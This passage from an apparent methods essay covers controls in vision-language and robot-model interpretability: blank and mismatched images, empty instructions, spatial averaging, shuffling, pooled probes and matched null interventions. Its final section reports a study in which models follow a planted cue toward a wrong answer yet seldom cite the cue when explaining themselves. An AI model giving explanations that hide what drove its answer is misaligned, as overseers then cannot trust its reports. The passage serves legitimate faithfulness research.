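which gives a ≈ 97% and b ≈ 71%. So the model mostly became readier to answer "below". The paper calls this amplifying a prior, which is fair if the prior includes whatever the wording suggests, but the habit of answering "above" became weaker.

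### Fourteen models

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* repeats the accuracy test on thirteen more models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and reports the same three patterns in every capable one. It treats SmolVLM-2.2B, which was near chance on everything, as the only model that failed at left/right, but Gemma-3-4B (49.5%) and SpaceQwen-3B (50.2%) were also at chance on it. The positive control therefore worked in eleven of the fourteen models. The other three were already guessing, so an unchanged score on a blank picture would mean very little for them.

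On front/back, six models scored between 22% and 38%, clearly below chance. Three scored between 42% and 46%, within two standard errors of chance, and the remaining five scored between 47% and 53%. The reversal got stronger with model size in the InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families, while the largest Gemma-3 model partly recovered.

For above/below questions, the paper reports about the same accuracy with and without the picture in every capable model. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached a balanced accuracy of 94.6% with pictures. If it does nearly as well without them, the wording of the questions almost determines the answer in this benchmark, and the result reflects the questions as much as the models.

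Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on other benchmarks support the same conclusion. When asked whether an object was on or under a table, the model scored 99.5% with the right picture and 47.6% with a wrong one. When asked whether one object was in front of or behind another on a tabletop, it scored 99.5% with the picture and 50% with a grey one. So the model can use pictures to judge both relations, and it fails only on particular kinds of question.

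### Is a blank picture too strange?

The off-distribution objection to overwriting internal states also applies to blank inputs. A model trained on photographs may process a grey rectangle abnormally, or detect that the image is blank and switch to a strategy it wouldn't otherwise use.

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* addresses this with four more replacements for the original picture: a black picture, random noise, the original with its patches shuffled (which also tests whether layout matters), and a real photograph from another question about the same axis. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

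| Questions | Real | Grey | Black | Noise | Scrambled | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 82.6 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 54.1 | 50.7 |
| Above/below | 69.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 60.5 | 68.6 |
| Front/back | 31.6 | 46.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 48.9 | 45.7 |

The mismatched photograph is the strongest of these controls because it has ordinary objects, edges and textures and differs only in belonging to another question. A fall in accuracy is therefore hard to blame on a strange input. If accuracy holds, the model isn't using what the picture shows, which is a stronger finding than that it can answer without a picture. Here the mismatched results are within 2 points of the grey ones on every axis.

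The paper counts all five replacements as agreeing, but scrambling the picture lowered above/below accuracy by 9 points, which is more than chance would easily explain with 376 questions. The scrambled pictures most likely disturbed or misled the model, since removing the picture did not lower accuracy.

A mismatched picture can mislead as well. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), models rated how concrete words are and how easily they call up an image. Their errors were generally larger with photographs shuffled between words than with a white picture or no picture. A fall in accuracy after a mismatch may therefore exaggerate how much the model relied on the right picture. In *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026), however, which tested models that look up stored memories, a wrong photograph gave the same score as no photograph, with six questions scoring higher and six lower.

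Blanking an image can have a different effect from removing it. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) reports that SmolVLM, choosing driving actions from views of a road, kept its choice on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the view, but changed its choice on 90% of frames when the image was missing. Testing only the missing image would have suggested that SmolVLM's choices depended heavily on what the road looked like.

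### Answering from the question alone

Goyal and colleagues in 2017 and Agrawal and colleagues in 2018 were among those who showed that models could do well on questions about images by exploiting patterns in the questions. Removing the picture has since become a routine check. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave every model all 960 questions a second time without the picture, or with a grey one if the model required a picture. It then recomputed its main measure on only the questions that the model had missed the second time, which numbered between 317 and 498 depending on the model.

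Scores without the picture need a correction for guessing. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where the two a's are accuracy without and with the picture, and c is the accuracy from guessing. On two visual benchmarks, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a model with 3 billion parameters seemed to keep 83% and 85% of its accuracy without pictures. After the correction, it kept 27% and 66%.

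Ye and colleagues also used grey pictures during training. They trained the same model on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers, either with the diagrams or with grey rectangles in their place, and tested both versions with real diagrams. Training with diagrams raised accuracy by 23.8 points, and training with grey rectangles raised it by 12.5. In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, grey training achieved 78% of the full gain. The models had therefore learned much of their improvement without diagrams. Blanking the diagrams only at test time would not have revealed this, because neither version of the smaller model improved by more than 4 points without them, which makes the gain look visual.

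Finding a point in a plot from a description such as "the lowest point" can't be done without seeing the plot, and on this task training on grey images produced essentially none of the improvement. This task is the positive control for the training experiment.

#### Probes that read the question

A probe needs a question-only baseline too, because it may predict the answer from the question's wording. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, trained probes on four vision-language models given simple drawn scenes. The probes predicted the colour of a marked object, which side had more dots, the position of one object relative to another, or the full shape of a partly hidden object. For each task, Xu and colleagues trained a second probe on the model's internal states when it was given the question without an image.

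These second probes were near chance on the first three tasks but did better on hidden shapes. The question lists four of the six possible shapes, so a probe that learns to read the list can rule out two. Guessing at random from the list gives 25%, compared with about 17% from all six. The probes on image states still beat the question-only probes in most layers. The 94% result for above and below would be easier to interpret with a baseline like this.

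### Robots without instructions

The same control works for other parts of an input. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, so researchers can blank out the instruction and keep the images. Grant, Zhao and Wang did this for *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) in LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. The table gives some of the resulting success rates.

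| Model | Tasks | Normal instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| π0.5 | Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |

Whether a model can perform tasks without instructions depends heavily on the test set. In the Object tasks, the scene usually shows which object the robot should move. The ten Goal tasks all take place in the same kitchen, so the model needs the instruction to identify the task.

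A robot can fail the intended task and still move. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six models an empty instruction on the Goal tasks. The robot started moving in every episode, and with five of the models it completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. This behavior resembles the habit of answering "above", and it doesn't show up in the usual success rate, which counts only the intended task.

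For language inputs, the equivalent of a mismatched photograph is a valid instruction for a different task. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and four models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success on the Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the model responds to the instruction even though it doesn't use it to choose the object.

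That 64.9% is also about twice the 31.6% that π0.5 achieved with an empty instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports 62% to 72% for unreadable text on the same tasks. The set-ups differ, but an empty string may well disrupt π0.5 in addition to removing information. Training a model without instructions from the start avoids this problem, because a missing instruction then matches its training. In *LangForce* (2026), such a model succeeded at 44.6% of kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with instructions.

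#### Inside the robot models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) examined the internals of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions ("left" for "right"), objects that were not in the scene, and an empty string. They then estimated how much each layer contributed to the resulting change in the model's error, measured against the recorded movements.

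Instructions that named an absent object had a small effect, although Wulff and Cangelosi had expected a large one because such instructions make the task impossible. The effect in GR00T was about the same as that of a synonym. Empty instructions and reversed directions had much larger effects. In GR00T, reversing a direction changed the overall pattern of internal states comparatively little but had one of the largest effects on the movements. In terms of the linear readout, a large gain amplified this small change.

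The layer estimates are more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5. Most come from a gradient approximation, whose results had a correlation of 0.95 with those from actually replacing the activations in GR00T, but only 0.09 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave opposite signs. Comparing the robot's behavior with the original demonstration also can't show whether it correctly obeyed the reversed instruction or was merely confused, because it would move away from the recorded path in both cases.

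### From the whole input to one variable

A blank input removes all the information in the picture at once. If the dog model's accuracy falls to chance on grey pictures, its answers depend on the picture, but this result doesn't show whether the relevant information passes through layer 12 or bypasses it. It also doesn't show that the model used the dog's position, because the model might have used brighter grass that happened to lie under the dogs on the left.

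To narrow this down, an experiment needs inputs that differ in one property and an intervention on one variable. Xu and colleagues ran interchange interventions between images that differed only in the feature that decides the answer. As a control, they copied states from an unrelated image with the same correct answer as the image whose states were overwritten. In early and middle layers, states from the paired image moved the scores towards that image's answer more often than the control states did. At the last layer they tested, this difference was less consistent, although probes could still decode some of the answers there.

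## Spatially averaged controls: does the readout use the layout or only the mean?

If the left-hand dogs stand on brighter grass, the later layers can get the answer from the overall brightness of layer 12's feature map, without using where anything is. To separate these possibilities, we can split the map into an average and a remainder. Let z_p(x) be the list of numbers at position p of the map for picture x, and let N be the number of positions. Then

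$$z_p(x) = \bar z(x) + r_p(x), \qquad \bar z(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} z_p(x)$$

The mean here covers the positions in a single picture, whereas mean ablation averages over many pictures. The remainder r_p is the value at position p minus the picture's mean, so the remainders in a map add up to zero.

Take a map with four cells and one channel. In map A the top left cell holds a 4, in map B the bottom right cell does, and all other cells hold 0:

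$$A = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Maps A and B both have a mean of 1, so a readout that averages first gives the same output for both. A readout that subtracts the right column from the left column returns 4 for A and −4 for B. If we replace each map by its own mean, every cell becomes 1, so the averaging readout's output stays the same and the column readout returns 0 for both maps.

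The result for the averaging readout is exact, and it follows from a short calculation. A linear readout can have a different set of weights w_p at each position. Split the weights in the same way as the map, into their average w̄ and a remainder v_p. Because r_p and v_p each add up to zero over the positions, the cross terms vanish:

$$Y = \sum_p w_p \cdot z_p + b = N\,\bar w \cdot \bar z + \sum_p v_p \cdot r_p + b$$

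The first term depends on the map only through its mean, and the second only through its layout. A readout that averages has the same weights at every position, so every v_p is zero and removing the layout does not change the output. The same holds if a nonlinear computation follows the average, because the average of N copies of z̄ is still z̄.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) built an image classifier whose output depends only on the spatial average of its patch features. The network computes features for small patches, at most 33 pixels wide, scores each patch with a linear classifier and averages the scores. Because the classifier and the averaging are both linear, averaging the features first would give the same result. The same property can be used to check the control's code. If a network averages its last feature map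 before a linear classifier, replacing all the values in each channel of that map with their spatial mean must leave every output unchanged, apart from rounding.

### Four versions of the map

The split suggests running the later layers on four versions of each feature map. Let m be the average of z̄ over a reference set of pictures.

| Version | Value at position p | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
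| Intact | z̄(x) + r_p(x) | This picture's mean and layout |
| Own mean, no layout | z̄(x) | This picture's mean |
| Own layout, dataset mean | m + r_p(x) | This picture's layout |
| Constant | m | Nothing about this picture |

The spatially averaged control keeps the picture's own mean and removes the layout. The full set of four versions is a design rather than an established protocol, and published experiments run parts of it, usually under names such as pooling, shuffling or permutation. The pattern of harm across the four versions, relative to the intact map, points to one of five interpretations.

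| Own mean, no layout | Own layout, dataset mean | Constant | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harm | Harm | The readout uses the mean, a summary statistic |
| Harm | None | Harm | The readout uses the layout, or flat maps disrupt it |
| Harm | Harm | Harm | The readout uses both, or any change disrupts it |
| None | None | Harm | Either the mean or the layout is enough |
| None | None | None | The map is constant, ignored or redundant |

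A readout that uses only the spatial mean can still get information about the picture, because the mean differs between pictures. It can encode the breed of the dog, the brightness of the grass or even the dog's position, if every cell records that position.

Xu and colleagues gave their probes only the average of all image tokens at a layer, yet at several layers the probes could still decode where one object was relative to another. So if spatial averaging doesn't hurt a readout, the readout doesn't need the arrangement of the cells at that layer, but the network may still use position because the average can carry that information.

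Researchers can tell whether the map in the last row is constant only if they measure the variation in each cell before averaging over positions. If they average first, A and B would look the same.

### Why a flat map can be abnormal

Replacing a feature map with its spatial mean zero-ablates the deviations from that mean. Ordinary feature maps are never flat, so a flat one may disrupt the later layers for reasons unrelated to layout.

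A threshold is enough to cause this. Suppose the next layer reacts only to values above 2 and adds up the excess. It returns 2 for both map A and map B, so it detects a dog regardless of where it is in the picture. On the flat map every value is 1, and the output drops to 0. A maximum over positions also drops, from 4 to 1, so both readouts would seem to depend on layout.

Normalisation can interfere with this control in two ways. Some networks normalise each channel across positions, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After spatial averaging, every position already holds the channel's mean, so the subtraction leaves only zeros and removes the information the control was meant to keep. Transformers usually rescale the vector at each position instead. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. For example, the average of 144 perpendicular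 vectors of length 1 has length 1/12. Normalisation stretches this average back to ordinary length, and the next layer receives 144 copies of a vector that may be unlike any real patch.

One remedy is to replace the remainder with its average over the reference pictures instead of with zero. The altered map keeps the usual differences between positions, such as a darker border, and loses only what is specific to this picture.

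#### Shuffling the positions

Flattening a map to its mean removes both the individual values and their arrangement. Shuffling the values to random positions removes only the arrangement, so it is a useful second control.

| Readout | Map A | Map B | A flattened | A shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total excess above 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Left column minus right column | 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 or −4 |

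If flattening the map harms the readout but shuffling it does not, the readout depends on the individual values but not on where they are. For a linear readout, the average output over all shuffles equals the output on the flat map, because each position receives every value equally often. A single shuffle only adds noise to that output.

What a shuffle tests depends on how it is done. Moving all the channels at a position together preserves facts such as "this patch is both red and round", while shuffling each channel separately destroys them. In a transformer, if the position labels move with the tokens, standard self-attention gives the same results in a different order, so the shuffle can't test whether the layout matters. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (Kutscher, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that efficient approximations of attention for long sequences are an exception.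 With these, using a better order than row by row raised accuracy by up to 3.01% on ImageNet and 13.35% on Functional Map of the World.

Shuffled maps are unnatural too. They put unrelated patches side by side, which may be why scrambled pictures hurt Qwen2.5-VL on above/below questions.

#### Swapping layouts

The third option is to add the mean of picture x to the remainder of another picture x′, giving z̄(x) + r_p(x′). This is an interchange intervention on the layout alone, so a readout that uses the layout should give the answer for x′.

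The two pictures should have similar means. Suppose x is map A, with mean 1, and x′ has an 8 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, so its mean is 2. The combination contains a 7 and three values of −1, and a layer whose outputs are never negative could not produce those −1s. The version that uses the dataset mean can fail in the same way.

### Image classifiers with the layout removed

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) had already applied two of these controls to a convolutional network in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They trained linear classifiers on the network's feature maps to recognise the objects in photographs. They then repeated this with two altered versions of the maps. In one, they shuffled the positions differently for each picture but applied the same shuffle to all its channels. In the other, they kept only each channel's maximum.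 The table gives mean average precision in percent, which is higher when the right pictures are ranked nearer the top.

| Layer | Intact | Shuffled | Maximum only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

By layer 5, a classifier with no information about position did nearly as well as one with the whole map. In layers 3 and 4, a classifier given only the maximum did better than one given the intact map, perhaps because it had far fewer numbers to overfit. Scores were lower after shuffling, but shuffling adds noise for a linear classifier, so these drops overstate the value of the layout.

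The result depends on the task. When the network also had to locate each object, keeping only the maximum from layer 5 cut the score from 47.6 to 25.4. A readout therefore needs the layout in this feature map to locate objects, but can almost do without it when location isn't part of the task.

#### Testing the trained network or training a new one

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik trained a new classifier for every version of the map. In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020), Fan, Xian and colleagues compared that approach with altering a network that was already trained. They shuffled the feature maps in the last 30% of layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network, and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

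| Shuffled in training | Shuffled in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 74.10% |
| No | Yes | 23.49% |
| Yes | Yes | 74.07% |
| Yes | No | 73.74% |

A network trained with shuffled maps lost almost no accuracy, so the task does not require the layout in these layers. The original network's accuracy dropped to 23.49% because it could not handle maps unlike those in its training. Without this comparison, the drop would suggest that classification depends heavily on layout.

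The original network may still have used the layout, relying on arrangements that the retrained network learned to do without. Fan and colleagues also shuffled each channel separately, so some of the damage may come from breaking up combinations of features rather than from moving them. Retraining tests whether a network could manage without the layout. To test what a particular network uses, an experiment has to alter that network without retraining it, using a replacement that the network can process normally.

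When Fan and colleagues shuffled spatial positions in the last 54% of the layers during both training and testing, accuracy was still 71.44%. It fell to 57.05% when they shuffled the last 77%. In another version, they averaged the map after a middle layer and replaced all later convolutions with layers that have no spatial extent. This is close to a spatially averaged control with retraining, and it produced a similar accuracy curve. In ResNet-50, a deeper network, removing the layout by averaging in about half of the layers lowered accuracy by 6.92 points on a reduced version of ImageNet.

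Discarding the layout matters least in late layers, because each cell there already covers a large part of the picture and can represent the arrangement of fur, ears and legs by itself.

#### Patches and pixels in vision transformers

For vision transformers, the size of the shuffled image pieces matters most. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces before giving them to trained models. The transformers lost less accuracy than convolutional networks. They did best when the pieces matched the patches the model divides the image into, because shuffling then moves the patches without changing their contents.

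*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) shows that a vision transformer relies much more on the layout of pixels within patches than on the layout of the patches themselves. Removing the position embeddings, which makes the order of the patches irrelevant, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%. Swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels, in the same way for every image, left each patch with 256 pixels from all over the image and lowered accuracy by up to 25.2%.

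### Permuted image tokens in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder usually turns the picture into a grid of tokens, and a language model receives these tokens alongside the question. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, shuffled the 576 image tokens of LLaVA 1.5 7B before they reached the language model.

| Benchmark | Original order | Random order |
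|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.2% | 77.35% |
| POPE | 87.3% | 87.10% |
| GQA | 61.36% | 58.62% |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.59% | 56.26% |

Qi and colleagues also averaged the tokens into fewer and fewer groups, retraining the model each time. With a single token for the entire picture, the largest loss on three of these benchmarks was 8.5%. They conclude that the model treats a picture largely as a "bag of tokens", and argue that the image vectors are so long that they drown out the signal for token order. Their lengths run from about 10 to 1,000, compared with at most about 1 for text.

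They also acknowledge that the benchmarks may hardly test layout. POPE, for example, asks whether an object is present in the picture, which can be answered without knowing the layout. Another problem with the conclusion is that the shuffle happens after the vision encoder has processed the patches in their proper places. If each token's channels record where its patch was, the language model can recover the layout from the shuffled tokens.

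#### Order information in the background

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026) shows that the tokens do record this. It used pictures of three coloured squares in a row and asked the model for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. Qwen2-VL-7B represents each picture as a 12 by 12 grid of tokens, and each square covers 2 by 2 of them. A linear probe learned to classify a square as left, middle or right from its tokens. On the empty background, the same probe's predictions formed vertical strips around the squares.

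The squares always occupied the same places, so some of this pattern could be a label for each column that is the same in every picture. The paper finds that the encoder represents both absolute and relative position. In either case, the information is available at tokens with no object.

The next experiment took the tokens around the left and right squares from a second picture and swapped them between the two sides while keeping the colours the same. Swapping whole strips made the model switch to the colour of the square on the other side. Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. The strips contain many more tokens, which might make any intervention on them stronger, but disruption alone would not explain a consistent switch to the opposite square.

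To remove this source of position information, the experimenters replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the centre of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the chance level of 33.3%. After these replacements, exchanging only the squares' tokens did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20 of the language model. The language model apparently derived the order from the positions of the tokens in its input.

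The model therefore has two sources of spatial information, the content of the tokens and, more weakly, their order. If LLaVA works similarly, Qi and colleagues' shuffle disrupted only the weaker source, so we would expect performance to drop only slightly even if LLaVA relies on layout.

An experiment on photographs shows that position can also act through the mean. In the same paper, adding the probe's position directions to the image tokens corrected 54.5% of a smaller Qwen model's errors about spatial relations, while adding random directions corrected 13.1%. As the formula is written, every token receives the same vector, so the intervention shifts the spatial mean and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. However, the strength of the intervention varied from picture to picture, so some of the gain may come from how it was chosen.

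In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) traced how information spreads through the vision encoders of three models that read scatter plots. They copied tokens from one plot into another and checked whether the answer changed to match. At the first layer, copying only the tokens that contained data points always changed the answer. In deeper layers this worked less often, the remaining tokens kept or gained influence, and copying either group alone never worked as well as copying the entire layer. Intervening only on the tokens that contain an object can therefore miss much of the information about it.

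### Pooled and spatial probes

Averaging is also the most common way to prepare a feature map for a probe. When the probe fails, the information may be missing from the map, or the averaging may have hidden it. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) distinguishes these cases by keeping the image encoder fixed and changing only the readout.

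The main task uses pictures with one small target, a circle or triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other objects. The probe must identify the target's colour and shape. Each picture has an edited partner in which the target has swapped colour or shape with another object. The swap changes the right answer but keeps the total amount of each colour and shape the same. A pair counts only if the probe gets both pictures right.

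They compared four inputs to the probe: the encoder's own summary vector, the plain average of all 729 patches, a weighted average, and the average of only the patches that contain the target. The weighted average uses a learned vector q. The weight of patch i grows with the match between its content and q,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\operatorname{LN}(x_i)\cdot q}{T}$$

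where LN normalises the patch vector x_i and T controls how sharply the weights concentrate. The table gives the percentage of pairs with two right answers. In the second task all objects are black and the target's shape is the answer. The third uses photographs with two questions each, such as the colour of the upper animal and the colour of the lower one.

| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape only | Photographs |
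|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's summary | 3.2 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| Plain average | 3.5 | 58.9 | 4.3 |
| Weighted average | 93.5 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Average over the target | 99.3 | 97.9 | 33.0 |
| Chance | 2.8 | 25 | 1 |

The patches contained the information, but a plain average did not provide it. On the photographs, a probe given only the questions scored 2.3%, so the plain average added only 2 points. The low ceiling of 33.0% is probably due largely to noisy colour labels and objects with several colours.

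#### Dilution or clutter?

Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain the failure with a short derivation. If an edit changes M of the N patches by an average amount Δ and leaves the others alone, the plain average changes by only

$$\Delta \bar z \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\Delta$$

If a variable changes in only 4 of 729 patches, averaging over all the patches reduces the change to about half a percent of its original size, and squared measures of variation shrink by a factor of about 33,000. A variable that clearly encodes the target can then look constant.

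But a small change is still readable if nothing else changes. When the target was alone in the picture, the plain average gave at least 99.6% accuracy, although the target was just as small. The difficulty comes from other objects, which also change the average. To measure this, Michalkiewicz and colleagues divided the variation caused by irrelevant objects by the change caused by editing the target. For the plain average, this ratio was 7 with 10 to 19 other objects and more than 15 with 40 or more. For the weighted average, it stayed near 0.3.

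The failing probe was not guessing at random either. Its accuracy rose by 28.4 points when the number of objects with the target's shape but a different colour increased from one to three, and fell by 24.9 points when objects with the other possible target shape were added. A readout that uses total amounts behaves this way, and the edited pairs can detect it because they keep those totals fixed.

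The weighted average still doesn't use the layout. Its weights depend on what each patch contains, so shuffling the patches would leave its output unchanged. Its success shows that the individual values matter, but not whether their arrangement does. For the photographs, it can respond to "upper" and "lower" only through clues in the patch vectors themselves, much like the strips in the background tokens.

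#### Counting coloured blocks

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (October 2026) shows a similar gap. It tests models on objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, with each object shown from two opposite sides. Probes on averaged patch features could estimate the total number of blocks and the number of colours, but they gave the exact count for every colour on at most 3.5% of objects. An attention-based probe with access to all patches did so on 61.7% of objects for the vision encoder of Qwen3.5-27B, and on 65.0% at the input to its language model. The model itself gave the correct counts on 3.0%.

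These figures overstate the effect of averaging, because the probes that reached 3.5% learned from the 100 benchmark objects and the attention-based ones from 800 separate objects. Scores were still rising as the training set grew. In principle, counting also doesn't require the layout. If each patch recorded its share of a red block, the number of red blocks would be proportional to the average. The two views complicate this, because a block visible from both sides contributes twice.

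### Averages over text and over time

The split into a mean and a remainder works for any set of positions. "The dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" contain the same words, so their word vectors have the same average if those vectors don't depend on position. After the first attention layer, the averages are no longer the same, because each token's vector also contains information from the tokens before it. Averaging the tokens of a later layer can therefore preserve a lot of information about word order, just as averaging image tokens preserves spatial relations.

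Massive activations make a plain average over text tokens risky. In LLaMA2-7B, averaging over 100 tokens would spread the largest activation over every position as a value of roughly 26, more than 100 times the typical value. It is better to leave the first token and other tokens with extreme activations unchanged and average the rest. The average should also exclude padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a common length.

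Averaging a video over its frames removes the order of events. A clip of a dog running from left to right has the same average frame as the clip played backwards. For video, the four versions are the intact sequence, its average frame repeated, its changes over time added to the dataset's average frame, and one constant frame.

Yin, Cai and colleagues ran several controls of this kind in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026). A probe received a description of an object that had left the view, along with features from a video of the room, and had to predict the object's direction from the camera. They kept the probe fixed and changed the features of the earlier frames. The table shows how many degrees each change added to the error.

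| Change | V-JEPA2 | Wan | VideoMAE | CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the current frame | 10.3 | 10.0 | 2.1 | −3.4 |
| Set all visual features to zero | 9.7 | 13.6 | 6.1 | −0.8 |
| Shuffle the earlier frames | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reverse the earlier frames | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

For V-JEPA2 and Wan, the probe depended on the content of the earlier frames but hardly on their order, which is consistent with it reading a summary over time. Reversing the frames had a small effect in V-JEPA2 (95% interval 0.2 to 4.6 degrees). For VideoMAE and CogVideoX, shuffling the frames did no harm, but neither did removing the history, within the measurement uncertainty. The probe may not use the history at all in these two models, so shuffling can't test whether it uses the order.

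Yin and colleagues kept the time labels and the final frame in place, so the shuffle separated the contents from their proper times. But it has the same limitation as permuting the image tokens. A video encoder combines information from different frames before the probe receives them, and a frame's features may record when it occurred. Shuffling the frames before they enter the encoder would prevent this, but the encoder would then be processing a video unlike any in its training data.

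## Matched nulls for interventions and for whole networks

Suppose researchers find a direction in layer 12 that seems to encode the dog's position. They push the feature map along it, and the answer changes from "left" to "right". The push may have worked for reasons unrelated to position, so they need to know how much of the effect remains when the position information is gone. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, defines the difference as

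$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_{\text{target}}) - \Delta(I_{\text{null}})$$

where Δ(I) is the change in the output after intervention I. Compared with random noise, the location vectors that Kang and colleagues added have a specificity of about 35 points.

This number depends on the choice of null, and the table lists four common nulls. A donor is a run whose internal values researchers copy into another run.

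| Null | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Place and length of the push | Any relation to the data |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The data and the fitting procedure as well | The match between labels and inputs |
| Donor with a different value | The copying, with values from a real run | The particular value under test |
| Neutral donor | The copying, and the input's length and format | Any value of the property |

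A random direction is a weak null. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/64. If only one direction matters to a linear readout, a random push therefore has about 1/64 of the effect of an equally long push along that direction. A *covariance-matched* direction, drawn from the directions in which the network's activations vary, can provide a stricter null. Refitting the direction on scrambled labels is usually stricter still.

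The same holds for nulls that repeat a search. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained language models so that a small circuit, a subset of the connections between components, was enough for a given task. Circuits chosen by removing connections in random order were on average 103 times as large as these circuits. Running the same search without changing the model's weights gave circuits 7.4 times as large, and they were larger than the trained ones in 29 of 32 settings. Training therefore shrinks the circuits, but the random comparison would have exaggerated this effect more than tenfold.

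### Does an explanation reuse the cue behind the answer?

In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh used several of these nulls to study how language models explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a cue, a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Without the cue, the three main models chose that option about 22% of the time. The cue raised this rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen the option, the models attributed their answer to the cue in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

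An explanation can depend on the cue without mentioning it, so we can't tell from the text alone whether the model reuses the cue. To test this, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed and changed either the cue or the model's internal states.

#### Donors with the right cue, another cue or none

One experiment copied states from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. This moved the readout, based on the probabilities for the explanation's next word, by 0.194. States from a donor whose cue named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect is therefore independent of which option the cue named, so the 0.194 shift is weak evidence that the explanation draws on whatever produced the answer.

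Making a neutral donor by deleting the cue shortens the prompt and shifts every later token to an earlier position. In an early version of the experiment, this misalignment alone produced an effect of the expected size. Eftekharizadeh then replaced the cue with neutral text of the same length. With this correction, the part of the effect that depended on the cued option was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

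#### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

Another experiment looked for the cue in the state at the last token before the answer. For question i and cued option c, Eftekharizadeh modelled this state as

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

where α depends on the question and β on the cued option. Changing the cue from option X to option X′ leaves α the same, so the difference between the two runs gives an estimate of β for X′ minus β for X. Rescaled to length 1, this difference is the direction v for that swap.

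In Llama-3.2-3B, the estimates predicted the differences for new questions with an R² of 0.95, so the state clearly encodes the cued option. To test whether the explanation uses it, Eftekharizadeh removed the state's component along v,

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved towards those for the other cue. On a scale where 1 is the effect of really changing the cue, they moved by 0.0028 (interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). This is small, but it beat a covariance-matched random direction in all three repetitions.

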